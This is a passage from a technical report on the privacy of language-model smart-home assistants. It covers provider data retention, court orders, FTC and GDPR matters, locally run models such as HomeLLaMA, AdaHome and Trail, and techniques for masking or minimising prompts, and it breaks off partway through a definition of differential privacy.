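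These rates overstate the risk from a single message, since one revealing reply out of five was enough to count. The tasks also didn't involve home control, but Alexa+ can draw on earlier conversations when it contacts outside services, and the clues appeared under that same condition. The researchers recommend asking only about the practical need, such as whether the hotel room has a refrigerator, and getting the user's approval if a message could still reveal something sensitive.

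### Courts and police

OpenAI and Anthropic both state that legal orders override their retention limits. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve outputs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered API customers without a zero-retention agreement and applied until that September. OpenAI could therefore have kept the responses it sent to a smart-home hub that summer for longer than the 30-day limit.

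Police can also seek a particular home's data. While investigating a death in Bentonville, Arkansas, in 2015, police obtained a warrant for recordings from the suspect's Echo speaker. Amazon contested it and handed over the data in 2017, after the suspect consented. The police also had smart water meter readings showing that 140 gallons were used between one and three in the morning, which they took as a sign that someone had hosed down the patio. Prosecutors dropped the case later that year. The meter readings were the more striking evidence because the meter recorded them without anyone speaking to it, and the police might have misinterpreted them.

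### The companies' record since 2019

In 2019, journalists showed that people were listening to recordings that many customers assumed only machines would process. Bloomberg reported in April that Amazon staff and contractors transcribed Alexa recordings, which came with an account number, the customer's first name and the device's serial number. In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings from a contractor, including 153 in which nobody appeared to have said the wake phrase. The Guardian then reported that contractors reviewing Siri recordings heard medical conversations and couples having sex. Apple suspended the program and later asked users for consent, and Google paused its reviews in the EU after Hamburg's data protection authority intervened.

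In all of these cases the assistants worked as promised and the companies learned from the data they received, as in the honest-but-curious model. The accidental recordings fit that model poorly because the household never meant to send them. Amazon now checks the wake word again in its cloud and stops processing if the check fails, but by then the device has already sent some audio.

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon had broken its own promises by keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to delete transcripts when parents requested it. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle the case but denied breaking the law. It said it had consulted the FTC before launching its children's service, required parents' consent, and let parents delete recordings. The settlement required Amazon to delete inactive child accounts, and the company now says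 it removes children's profiles after 18 months without activity.

In a separate case that year, the FTC alleged that staff at Ring, Amazon's camera company, had been able to watch customers' private videos. Ring paid $5.8 million. Press reports often combine the two cases. Gizmodo attributes the $25 million to both, while Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* gives a total of around $30 million.

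Apple agreed to pay $95 million at the end of 2024, and Google $68 million in January 2026, to settle class actions over accidental recordings. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies had disclosed or used private conversations for advertising, which both companies denied. Because the cases settled, no court decided whether the allegation was true.

The children's case is the strongest evidence for assuming a curious provider. A parent who used the deletion tools would have believed the data was gone, but according to the FTC, Amazon still had it. For that family, it would have been correct to assume that the company kept everything.

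### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires a company to have a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data. The company may collect only the data it needs for that purpose and must not keep it longer than necessary. People can request a copy of their data and, in many circumstances, its deletion. Stricter rules apply to health data and biometric data, such as a voiceprint used to identify someone. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

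The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, applied these duties to voice assistants in its 2021 guidelines. A company needs no separate consent to read data from the speaker to carry out a request, but it does need consent to read it for training the system, identifying people by voice, or building profiles for personalized content or ads. The board also objects to keeping data until the user deletes it, which is the default under Amazon's US terms. It wants companies to delete accidental recordings for which they have no legal basis, and to stop bundling an assistant with unrelated services in one account.

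These rules leave unclear when device logs count as sensitive data because of what they could reveal. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the stricter rules for sensitive data also cover data that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. In that case, publishing a partner's name could disclose someone's sexual orientation. Bathroom lights that come on four times a night can similarly suggest an illness, but the ruling does not settle whether a log of them counts as health data when the company has drawn no conclusion from it. If every such log counted, companies would need much stronger grounds to store ordinary device states.

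Providers may also use the data to train models. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on voice assistants predate assistants built on large language models. In a December 2024 opinion, the board accepted that a company's legitimate interests can sometimes justify using personal data to develop AI models, if the company's need outweighs the effect on the people concerned. This has to be judged case by case, and companies and regulators may reach different conclusions.

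People without accounts may find it hard to use their rights under the GDPR. Under Amazon's US terms, the customer agrees on behalf of everyone who uses Alexa under the account, but the GDPR does not allow one adult to consent for another in this way. The regulation exempts purely personal activities, so a family that runs a hub at home generally has no duties under it towards guests, but the company that processes the data is not exempt. Google advises camera owners that they may need a notice or visitors' consent, which leaves part of the work to the customer.

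OpenAI lets customers store API data in Europe only if it has approved them for special retention controls, and ordinary households with a smart-home hub are unlikely to get that approval. The GDPR still applies when a household's prompts leave the EU, but it then has to cover data on servers in another country.

The law regulates what a company may do with a prompt after receiving it. A provider that complies fully can still read the sentence about the last adult going to bed, and a regulator usually learns of a breach only after someone complains or talks to the press. Technical protections that prevent the company from reading the data would not depend on its conduct in the same way.

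### How people judge the risk

People see more privacy risk when a home assistant sends data over the internet or shares it with third parties. In *Privacy across the boundary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 412 people in China to rate the privacy risk of different uses of home assistants from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.59 for data that stayed on the device, 4.55 for data that moved within the home, and 4.89 for data sent over the internet. Sharing with the assistant's provider averaged 4.66, and sharing with third parties 4.85. These increases were statistically significant but at most about a third of a point, and participants saw some risk even when nothing left the device.

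The 40 people interviewed described sharper boundaries than the ratings suggest. One compared sharing data with third parties to hiring a bodyguard who invites strangers into the house. Telling participants that the data was encrypted lowered the rating for internet transmission to about that of data kept at home. This reassurance would be partly misplaced with a cloud assistant because the provider can still read the data, as participants recognized in discussion. They were more sceptical of anonymization by third parties, which one said meant little without knowing whether the recipient had agreed to the rules.

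The survey excluded device-control commands, which are central to a smart home, because the researchers judged that these functions worked mainly on the device and did not need an outside company. That is wrong for Alexa+, Gemini for Home and any hub that calls a cloud model, and users who make the same assumption will underestimate what they disclose. One participant said that learning smart lights could reveal sleep patterns had made them feel "more vulnerable overall".

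## Running the language model at home

That survey assumes that device control stays on the device. This is largely true for a household that runs the language model itself. The home hub sends its prompt to a computer on the home network, so no model company receives it. In Goldreich's terms, the company's view is empty, so it learns nothing, and the household no longer depends on retention periods or promises about training. But the household has to supply the hardware and accept a smaller model, which handles some requests less well.

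### The hardware a local model needs

According to Home Assistant's *Ollama* page, the owner installs Ollama, a program that runs language models, on a Mac, Windows or Linux computer and gives the hub the computer's address. The hub can then download a model. The default is a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

Memory is the main constraint. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 15 GB at 16 bits per parameter, about 7.5 GB at 8 bits and under 4 GB at 4 bits, plus working space for the prompt. Using fewer bits can reduce accuracy. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (Zhou, 2026) describes a test of small models for Home Assistant in which the 16-bit and 8-bit versions stayed accurate, but the 4-bit version was noticeably worse at choosing the right device service. Replies took five to six seconds on a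 computer without a graphics card.

The prompt, including the exposed devices, also has to fit within the local model's token limit. The hub sets this limit to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) by default. Owners can raise it, but this uses more memory. Home Assistant recommends exposing fewer than 25 entities to a local model, whereas the forum user whose model recited its device list had exposed more than 300. Home Assistant also warns that small models may lose track of a conversation when they have tools, and suggests setting up the same model twice, once with tools for controlling the home and once without them for talking.

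### Why small models do worse on vague requests

Huang and colleagues gave the same vague command and list of devices to GPT-4 and to LLaMA3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 named many relevant devices, while LLaMA3 mentioned only the lights and the music player. If someone announces a party without naming any device, the model has to connect parties with door locks, heating and speakers using what it learned in training, and a small model has learned fewer of these connections.

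Small models also make more obvious mistakes. In *TRAIL*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) tested versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on a home with two lights, a thermostat and a front-door lock. When asked to set the balcony light to 150%, the smallest model issued a command with that impossible value. When asked to secure the front door for the night, the largest issued a command to unlock it, then another to lock it. When asked only to turn off the light, all three turned off the one in the living room, although nothing indicated which light the user meant.

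Ordinary software can block an impossible brightness setting by checking it against the device's limits. The same kind of check can't catch a command sent to the wrong light, because turning off the living room light is a valid command.

### HomeLLaMA's training

With HomeLLaMA, Huang and colleagues transferred some of a cloud model's knowledge to a local one before anyone installed it. Simply training LLaMA3 on commands and actions that people had set up themselves improved its choice of devices by less than 10%, so the researchers made a larger set of examples:

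1. They picked 90 popular vague commands from the automation service IFTTT, with ten for each of nine kinds of task, such as lighting and climate control.
2. They repeatedly gave GPT-4 five of these commands and had it write a new one, either for another situation or in another style of speech. Software discarded a new command if its wording overlapped too much with an existing one.
3. GPT-4 labelled each command with every relevant device from a list of 39 common types. This produced about 14,000 pairs of commands and device sets.
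4. The researchers used the pairs to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and left LLaMA3's own parameters unchanged. This took about eight hours on one high-end graphics card.

GPT-4 saw invented commands and a generic list of devices, so the training disclosed nothing about any household that later used the system.

### From a command to a plan

When a user gives HomeLLaMA a command, the local model first lists the devices that would be relevant in an imaginary home with nearly everything (D_l). It then keeps only those that are also in the real home's set of devices (D_i), which gives D_l ∩ D_i. The adapter learned from examples based on the imaginary home's full device list, so it may work less well if the prompt lists only the real home's devices, though that would seem simpler. However, the model may overlook a device outside the full list's 39 types until the user mentions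 it.

The user can accept HomeLLaMA's plan, correct it ("Bedside lamp only, please") or reject it. If the user rejects it and gives permission, HomeLLaMA can send the command to a cloud model, hidden among false ones. Once the user accepts a plan, the local model condenses the exchange into a short profile with a topic, a preference, the command and the final plan. For example, a profile might record that "I am thirsty" means a latte from the coffee machine. If a new profile closely resembles an old one, the system merges them. For each new command, HomeLLaMA retrieves the three most similar profiles and adds them to the local model's prompt.

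SAGE sends comparable information about its users to a cloud model, so keeping these profiles at home prevents a large disclosure. It also concentrates a record of the household's habits on one computer. Zhou argues that such a record needs its own encryption, access controls and means of deletion.

### What the device relevance score measures

Huang and colleagues evaluated plans with the device relevance score, which compares the devices in a plan with those that people had marked as correct:

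DRS = (|G_l ∩ G_r| − |G_r − G_l|) / |G_r|

G_l is the correct set of devices and G_r is the set in the model's response. The score is the number of correct devices in the response minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of devices in the response. A score of 1 means every chosen device was correct, and −1 means none was.

Suppose the correct devices for "Party begins and let all the guests in!" are the front-door lock, the lights, the speaker and the thermostat. A model that chooses all four plus the robot vacuum scores (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. A model that chooses only the lights and the speaker scores (2 − 0) / 2 = 1, even though it misses the lock and the thermostat.

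The score ignores missing devices because it counts only the devices in the response, each of which is either correct or wrong. If p is the share that is correct, the score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. It therefore doesn't reflect the weakness the researchers had found in LLaMA3, which was leaving out relevant devices.

One test compared HomeLLaMA, with its cloud consultation switched off, to other systems on 100 commands from IFTTT. HomeLLaMA scored 0.51 when the model's output was nearly deterministic and 0.55 with more randomness, which means that about three quarters of the devices it chose were correct. This was close to HomeGPT, which used GPT-3.5, but below Sasha and SAGE, which used GPT-4. HomeLLaMA did better than two local versions of an earlier system, Thoughtful Things, built on Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-2. The 90 commands that seeded HomeLLaMA's training also came from IFTTT,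 which may have helped it.

HomeLLaMA used a moderate amount of graphics memory, peaking below 16 GB. Base models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters needed about 8 GB but performed poorly, while one with 13 billion performed better but needed at least 24 GB.

### A survey about confidence in privacy

The researchers also ran an online survey in which 100 volunteers rated plans from 1 to 5. HomeLLaMA, SAGE and the Gemma version of Thoughtful Things had produced the plans from the same commands and corrections. HomeLLaMA came close to SAGE on plan quality and scored highest for personalization, at around 4.35. On privacy it scored above SAGE and nearly as high as the fully local system.

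Participants rated how confident they were that the system would protect their data, so the privacy ratings measure trust. They judged recorded plans and could not observe what each system transmitted. Two assistants that sent out very different amounts of data could have received the same rating if participants had understood them the same way.

In a smaller study, ten of the participants talked to HomeLLaMA over 25 days, for 50 exchanges. Ratings for personalization and ease of use rose above 4.2, and by the end participants had almost stopped using the cloud model. The drop in cloud use is better evidence about privacy because it reflects actual disclosures, but the participants used a laboratory computer and spent about 46 minutes each with the system.

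### AdaHome: less reasoning for simple commands

In *AdaHome*, Lim, Li and Stein (2026) ran a model with 3 billion parameters on a computer that costs about £200 to £300 and has 16 GB of ordinary memory.

AdaHome first has the model classify each command as direct, indirect or ambiguous. A direct command gets a short prompt with no reasoning. For indirect and ambiguous commands, the model writes a brief draft, such as "Guests arriving requires lighting and heating adjustments," before the action. The system checks every action against a list of devices and permitted settings, and asks the user to confirm the plan when a command is ambiguous.

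The researchers tested 90 commands, 30 of each type, in a simulated home with 12 devices. For comparison, they rebuilt three earlier assistants on the same small model. The table shows the percentage of commands that each assistant handled successfully.

| Type and example | AdaHome | Sasha | SAGE | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Turn on bedroom light" | 86.7 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 41.1 |
| Indirect: "The room is too hot" | 86.7 | 63.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
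| Ambiguous: "I want to relax" | 88.9 | 30.0 | 84.4 | 92.2 |

Harmony's long reasoning hurt it on direct commands, where, in 37.8% of cases, it switched on devices nobody had mentioned. The rows are not directly comparable because a direct command had to produce exactly the right state, while a larger language model judged the other two types and accepted any sensible plan. With only 30 commands per type, Harmony's lead on ambiguous ones is a single command.

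AdaHome also learns preferences without retraining the model. It gives each earlier request i a weight:

w_i = S(v_new, v_i)³ × e^(−0.1 Δt_i)

S is the similarity between the new request and the old one, and Δt_i is the number of days since the old one. The weight w_i falls to about half after a week. The probability that a device should be on is Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i, where x_i is 1 if the user wanted it on and 0 if not.

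Suppose a user asked for a film night 14, 7 and 3 days ago with the lamp off, and yesterday with the lamp on. If the requests were worded identically, the weights are 0.25, 0.50, 0.74 and 0.90. The probability that the user wants the lamp on is then 0.90 / 2.39, or 38%, so one exception does not change the habit. If the user asks for the lamp on again today, the probability tomorrow will be 56%.

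In simulated sequences of eight requests, AdaHome reproduced a stable preference 87.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a system that placed past preferences in the prompt. After an exception, AdaHome returned to the old habit in 80% of cases, compared with 10% for the other system. AdaHome handles only on and off, so it can't learn that someone likes the thermostat at 19 degrees.

### Trail: choosing from a list

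Trail, the system that Masood and colleagues built, uses a decision model, which is a language model that scores a list of options instead of generating text, so the model never writes a command. They chose JevK5, which is based on a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5.

For each request, Trail has the model choose a room, then a device in that room, then an operation on that device. The options come from the home's current list of devices, so the model can't invent an option. A home with seven rooms, five devices in each and four operations per device has 7 × 5 × 4 = 140 possible actions, but the model compares only 7 + 5 + 4 = 16 options per request.

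Each list also includes "none". Trail multiplies the probabilities of the best options other than "none" and declines the request if the product is below 0.27. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Request | Room | Device | Operation | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dim the living room light to 40%" | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 | Sets the brightness to 40 |
| "Turn on the living room fan", in a home without one | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | Declines |

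In the second row, most of the probability for the device goes to "none", which leaves little for any real device. Once Trail has chosen an operation, ordinary code handles the numbers where it can. If the room is at 21 degrees and the user wants it two degrees cooler, the code subtracts two. When the user gives no figure, the model picks from a range of values and then narrows it. This is still a weak point. When asked to "make it a bit warmer" in a room at 21 degrees, Trail chose 26.

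The researchers based their tests on HomeBench, a collection of requests for 100 simulated homes with about 140 operations each. They used GPT-5 to reword the requests in everyday speech. In a second test, they changed the homes, for example by renaming devices, removing functions or hiding information. They mainly compared their system with a Qwen3.5 model of the same size that they had fine-tuned to write commands directly. The table shows the percentage of requests each system got exactly right.

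| Requests | Trail | Fine-tuned model that writes commands |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar homes, all wordings | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| Full instructions in the original wording | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Only the goal, such as "It is too bright in the kitchen" | 70.3 | 77.1 |
| Changed homes, all changes | 85.3 | 69.8 |
| Answer depends on a device's current state | 99.5 | 47.0 |
| Needed information is missing, so the system should decline | 88.5 | 24.5 |
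| Entirely new homes | 68.5 | 67.0 |
| Request depends on an earlier one | 75.6 | 42.5 |

Trail has a large lead on changed homes mostly because it does arithmetic in code and declines when it lacks information. The row for new homes may be the most relevant to a buyer whose home neither system has seen, and there the two score almost the same.

The goal-only score understates what either system can do, because GPT-5 reworded the requests but the correct answers stayed the same. In the example in its instructions, "Turn off the light in the kitchen" became "It is too bright in the kitchen". A system that dimmed the light in response to such a request would be marked wrong, though many people would prefer that. Even a much larger model would have to guess which action was expected.

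Masood and colleagues rebuilt AdaHome and ran it on the same tests, and it scored only 30.6% on familiar homes and 32.9% on changed ones. The test homes had many more operations than AdaHome's 12 devices did, some requests combined up to ten commands, and a request counted as failed if any part was wrong. A high score in a small simulated home is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will perform in a large real one.

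### A complete assistant without a cloud

These systems all start from text. *Speaking to the Edge* (Hewitt, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, describes a full voice assistant that runs at home. A small speaker with a screen detects the wake word and streams the recording to a computer in the house. There, OpenAI's open Whisper model converts the speech to text, a compressed Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters decides what to do, and another model reads the reply aloud.

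A gatekeeper program checks each change the language model proposes against a list of the home's devices and the values they accept before it reaches the devices. The gatekeeper blocked at least part of the response to 35 of 390 test commands. In 16 cases the model had chosen an option the device lacked, such as locking a window that could only open and close. It had invented an attribute in 12 cases, given an out-of-range value in 5, and named a device that did not exist in 2.

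The gatekeeper doesn't check whether a permitted action is sensible. In an earlier test, when asked to guard the home, the language model locked the front door but set the garage door to unlocked. Both values are on the list, so the gatekeeper would have allowed them.

Overall, the assistant carried out 82.1% of commands correctly. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 80.8%, so doubling the size helped little once the whole system was in place. For the vaguest requests, which concerned mood or atmosphere, Hewitt judged 67.5% of the larger model's plans fully relevant and 30% irrelevant, invalid or refusals. Users could often correct a mistake with one sentence. When asked to enable "arming" in the flat, the model set an alarm clock, but it locked the doors after the user explained that arming related to security.

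Hewitt tested the system in favourable conditions, playing recordings from a laptop 40 centimetres from the speaker in a quiet room, although some recordings included television or music. LEDs stood in for the lamps and appliances. The thesis also compared Whisper speech recognition models with cloud services. The largest model got about 6.5% of words wrong, similar to Amazon's transcription service and better than Google's. A smaller version got 10% wrong.

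### How far behind the cloud are local models?

The systems differ widely in the hardware they need and in whether anyone compared them with a cloud service.

| System | Parameters | Hardware in the test | Time per request | Cloud comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomeLLaMA | 8 billion | Under 16 GB of graphics memory | Slightly more than the cloud systems' 5 seconds | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| AdaHome | 3 billion | Computer costing £200 to £300 | 10 to 14 seconds | None |
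| Trail | 4 billion | Workstation graphics card | 0.17 seconds | None |
| Hewitt's assistant | 14 billion | Graphics card with 24 GB | 2.7 seconds, including a one-second wait for the speaker to finish | Speech recognition only |

Response time depends heavily on the hardware. AdaHome's design took a median of 1.3 seconds on Trail's graphics card, though with a different model. Many households would find a ten-second wait for a light too long, but a hub that matches simple commands itself would need the language model only for other commands.

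None of these tests includes a cloud model from 2026, so the current gap between local and cloud models is unknown. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and both kinds of model have improved since. The gap can't be large for fully specified commands, because small fine-tuned models already get more than 99% of them right in simulated homes. A current cloud model probably has a clear advantage on requests like the one about the party, but how much that matters to a household depends on how often people make such requests.

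### What still leaves the home

A smart home with its own server may still send data out. Zhou distinguishes "local-first" systems, which process data at home by default but may call the cloud with permission, from fully offline ones. Some systems described as running in the home keep device states and scheduling there but use a language model in a data centre. HearthNet, one of Zhou's examples, does this, so whatever it puts in its prompts reaches the model's provider.

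Even when the language model runs at home, speech is the first thing to check, because a cloud transcription service still receives the recordings, though not the device list. A cloud service that turns replies into speech receives sentences such as "The front door is now locked and the heating is at 17 degrees", which disclose device states as clearly as a tool result. Hewitt's assistant avoids both leaks by processing speech at home, which requires a powerful graphics card.

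Device makers may be a larger privacy risk. If a lock accepts commands only through its maker's cloud, the maker still learns when the local model locks the door each night. Devices once linked to Alexa or Google also keep reporting to those companies. To stop both, the owner has to unlink the devices and choose ones that the hub can control directly over the home network.

Remote access can also expose household data. Someone who checks the heating from the office needs a connection to the hub, often through a company's relay. The relay's operator can see when someone connected and from what network address. It can also read commands and device states unless only the phone and the hub can decrypt the traffic. Phone notifications usually pass through Apple's or Google's servers, so an alert that the back door is open may disclose that fact to those companies unless the app encrypts the text.

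A local model has no information beyond its training, so questions about the outside world also have to go to a search company. If someone asks whether a nearby pharmacy is open late, the company receives the question and the home's network address, from which it can guess the neighbourhood and that someone may be ill. It doesn't receive the hub's device list, which a cloud model would. However, a local model that writes its own search queries could include details from the user preferences it stores.

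An owner who runs the model at home may also still be sending data to the cloud without noticing. An automation may still send doorbell pictures to a cloud model, or an app such as Claude may still have permission to read the hub's history. Zhou recommends logging every call to a remote service, including the reason for it, the data sent, the service that received it, the result, whether the home acted on that result and whether the user had agreed. The owner could then see which requests left the house and change the settings that allowed them.

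## Sending less, and rewriting what is sent

A household that still wants a cloud model for harder requests can limit what the provider learns by having the hub withhold devices or their states, or reword messages before they are sent. Most of these measures reduce what the assistant can do.

### Choosing which devices the model may see

The simplest filter is the hub's list of exposed devices. According to *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)*, the forum user whose model had recited its device list later cut the exposed entities from 397 to 94 and reported that everything then worked. That user ran a local model and wanted to save memory, but with a cloud model the same cut would have kept the names and rooms of 303 entities from the provider.

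Owners have to keep the list up to date. In another forum thread, *WTH Are all new entities exposed to Assist by default?*, an owner with over 6,000 entities complained that the hub automatically exposes new ones whenever a device joins or reconnects.

Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* describes exposure as a safeguard against accidentally operating locks and garage doors by voice. The same list of exposed devices applies to the hub's own engine and any language model, so an owner can't expose the lock to the local engine while hiding it from a cloud model. The table applies some possible choices to the home with six devices.

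| What the owner withholds | What the provider can no longer tell | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| The front-door lock | That the lock exists, and whether it was open at 22:40 | "Lock the front door", even though the hub could have handled it at home |
| Mia's Night Light | A child's name, and that there is a nursery | Voice control of that lamp |
| All device states | Which lights are on, whether the television is playing, how warm the house is | "Is the front door locked?" and "Make it 20% brighter" |
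| The description of the heating script | That more than one adult lives there | The model may not know when to run the script |
| The whole device list | Which devices and rooms the home has | All control through the model, which can still answer general questions |

In every row, the provider still receives "I'm off to bed" and knows when it arrived.

A script can recover some of the lost functions. The owner could write a bedtime script that locks the door, turns off the lights and lowers the heating, and expose only that script to the model. The model would then need a single tool call, and the provider would learn that the bedtime script ran but not which devices it controls.

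Outside apps need a separate check, because Home Assistant's main connection gives them access to the whole hub by default. Home Assistant also has a separate address that limits an app to the exposed devices. Only the main connection can be made read-only, so an owner who wants both limits has to configure that one. The owner can then check what the app can see in a snapshot that the hub provides.

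### A prompt without device states

In 2025, Home Assistant's documentation recommended Stateless Assist, a version of its prompt for outside apps. Its code kept each device's names, type, description and area, and dropped everything else. According to a comment in the code, this should cause little loss of quality because actions don't depend on the current state.

A model doesn't need to know a device's state to handle "Turn off the hall light", but relative changes depend on the current state. The owner in *LLM Static Context* ran into this problem when trying to make the living room 20% brighter, after the ordinary prompt had also stopped including states. One reply advised writing a tool. If a script at home accepts "20% brighter", reads the current brightness and calculates the new level, the brightness never has to leave the house.

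To keep all device states at home, an owner also has to remove the GetLiveContext tool, and then the model can't answer any question about the state of the house.

### Placeholders for names, and coarser values

Redaction deletes a detail such as a name or address. Abstraction replaces it with something more general, such as "a child's lamp" for "Mia's night light". A placeholder is a code that the hub can turn back into the original detail. The hub might send "Turn on LIGHT_3" instead of "Turn on Mia's night light", and list the lamp as LIGHT_3 in ROOM_4. When the model issues a tool call for LIGHT_3, the hub switches on Mia's night light.

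Replacing room names with placeholders such as ROOM_4 loses nothing when the model only has to match two labels. But to act on "It's nap time", the model has to identify the room where a child sleeps, and the placeholder doesn't indicate which room that is.

Simple find-and-replace software also misses variations. It would catch "Mia's Night Light" but not "the little one's lamp", or "Maya" if the speech recognition misheard "Mia". If the codes that replace names stay the same, a provider that sees LIGHT_3 come on at 2 am every night can follow it as easily as a name. Changing the codes with each request would make this harder, but it would slow the replies, and the mix of devices would still help to link the messages.

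Home addresses are easier to withhold. Controlling a lamp never requires one, and a weather question needs only a region, though a taxi order needs the real address.

Making times and temperatures less precise gives limited protection. Changing 22:40 to "late evening" in the text doesn't hide the time if the message arrives at 22:40, so it helps only with records of past events and requests that can be sent later. Rounding the temperature to the nearest two degrees still shows whether the heating is set to 20 or 16. Civitarese and colleagues' model was good at recognizing when people were asleep, even though it had only an approximate time of day.

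### A command with no names in it

Suppose someone says, "Start the coffee machine at 5:15 on weekdays and leave the hall light on until I'm back at three." A filter for names, addresses and telephone numbers would pass this unchanged. From this one command, without weeks of monitoring the home, the provider would learn that the speaker gets up at about five, probably works an early shift, and is out until mid-afternoon.

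With placeholders for the values, the message becomes "Start DEVICE_1 at TIME_1 on weekdays and leave DEVICE_2 on until TIME_2." A cloud model could still write the automation, and the hub could then fill in the real devices and times. The provider would learn only that two devices follow a weekday schedule. But software in the home has to recognize that 5:15 is sensitive here, which takes some understanding of the sentence.

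### PAAC: a local model masks, a cloud model plans

*PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model on the user's device for this. The paper assumes an honest-but-curious cloud. Its example is a question about how much money Alice will have left if she has $1,234 in the bank and pays $1,000 in rent.

1. The user keeps a checklist of what counts as private. The local model compares the request with it and proposes placeholders, here BALANCE and RENT.
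2. Ordinary code checks that putting the values back would reproduce the original request. If not, it accepts only the proposals whose values really occur in the text. It saves them in a table on the device and never deletes an entry.
3. The cloud model receives the masked request and a list of tools, and plans the next step, subtract(BALANCE, RENT).
4. Code on the device restores the real numbers and runs the tool.
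5. The local model condenses the result into a short finding and masks it. The code also masks any value already in the table.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, up to ten times, until both models signal that the task is finished. The local model then writes the answer using the real values.

In a home, step 5 would address the problem of full snapshots. The local model would receive the result of GetLiveContext and could pass on "LOCK_1 is open" while leaving out the television and the nursery.

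PAAC protects the exact words on the checklist, but Yuan and colleagues deliberately leave the type of each placeholder unprotected because the cloud model needs it to plan. The placeholder RENT therefore reveals that Alice rents her home, and one called MEDICINE_REMINDER would reveal much more.

The main tests covered 50 airline and 115 retail customer-service tasks and 20 questions from GAIA, a set of open-ended problems for assistants that use tools. Further tests covered subjects such as maths, science and finance. Yuan and colleagues did not report a test on smart homes. Qwen3-4B did the masking and Gemini 3 Flash did the planning. The leak rate is the share of private details that remained word for word in the text sent to the cloud. The table gives results, in percent, under the strictest privacy checklist.

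| System | Airline: solved | Airline: leaked | Retail: solved | Retail: leaked | GAIA: solved | GAIA: leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAAC | 64.0 | 15.7 | 58.5 | 16.2 | 31.7 | 20.0 |
| Pattern matching, then the cloud model alone | 66.7 | 49.9 | 28.4 | 51.5 | 23.3 | 15.1 |
| PAPILLON, in which a local model rewrites the whole request | 54.7 | 94.4 | 39.8 | 95.5 | 35.0 | 86.7 |
| PRISM, which adds random noise to private details | 48.0 | 56.4 | 10.5 | 55.3 | 16.7 | 47.0 |

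PAAC leaked far less than the others on the customer-service tasks, where the private details included order numbers and product names that standard pattern matching doesn't recognize. On GAIA, pattern matching leaked slightly less than PAAC. Masking greatly reduced success on all three sets of tasks. Without it, PAAC solved 84.7% of the airline tasks, 89.8% of the retail tasks and 58.3% of the GAIA questions. Under strict privacy, those rates fell by 21 to 31 percentage points. A different planning method, which splits a problem into parallel parts, avoided the loss on GAIA but not on the airline or retail tasks.

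Masking still let through about one private detail in six on customer service, and the leak rate counts only literal matches, so a masked message that pointed to an illness without naming it would not count as a leak. A home that can run a 4-billion-parameter model could also use that model to handle most commands locally, as Trail does, so masking would matter mainly for requests the local model can't handle. Those requests are often vague, and the cloud model most needs information about the rooms and devices to interpret them. Yuan and colleagues report a similar weakness in travel planning, where the cloud model can't use its information about a place whose name the device has hidden.

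### The least a prompt needs to contain

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, turned data minimization, the GDPR's rule against collecting more data than necessary, into something measurable for prompts:

maximize Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ

Here x is the original prompt, and a specifies whether each personal detail in it is kept, abstracted or redacted. The rewritten prompt is τ(x; a), F is the model that answers it, and R puts the original details back into the answer. The aim is to find the most private prompt whose answer still has a quality of at least γ.

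Each detail in a prompt can be kept, abstracted or removed, so a prompt with five details has 3⁵ = 243 possible versions. The search first fixes any detail that spoils the answer when it is either removed or abstracted. It then tries the remaining versions in order of how much they disclose, starting with the most heavily redacted, until an answer passes. For open-ended requests, GPT-4o judged whether the answer was as good as the one to the full prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the model had to answer correctly five times in a row.

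The researchers tested this on 533 prompts from real chatbot conversations and from medical and legal questions. In the conversations, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the personal details and needed another 8.6% only in abstract form. The smallest model tested, a Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, needed 69.7% of the details unchanged. Stronger models handled missing details better, which helps households that use cloud models because they are stronger than local ones.

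A household could not use this search as a filter, though, because the quality check compares each answer with the answer to the full prompt, so the provider would have to receive that prompt. A practical filter must predict what to remove. When Zhou and colleagues had the same nine models make this prediction, they mostly disclosed more than necessary and tended to abstract details that they could have deleted. The 85.7% is therefore what a perfect filter could have removed, and current filters remove much less.

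Redacted details were fairly hard to guess. Two other models that saw only the rewritten text recovered 2.7% to 7.7% of them, depending on the dataset, and 5.6% to 14.9% of abstracted details. However, these were details such as names and places, and a chatbot rarely needs a name to give good advice. A smart-home request is about devices, rooms and states, so a home assistant probably couldn't work with as much redaction as GPT-5 did here.

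### Why random noise ruins a short command

Instead of deleting information, the hub could alter it at random before sending it. Local differential privacy sets a precise limit on what such a message can disclose. A random procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two messages x and x′ that the household might send, and any output y:

P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) = y]

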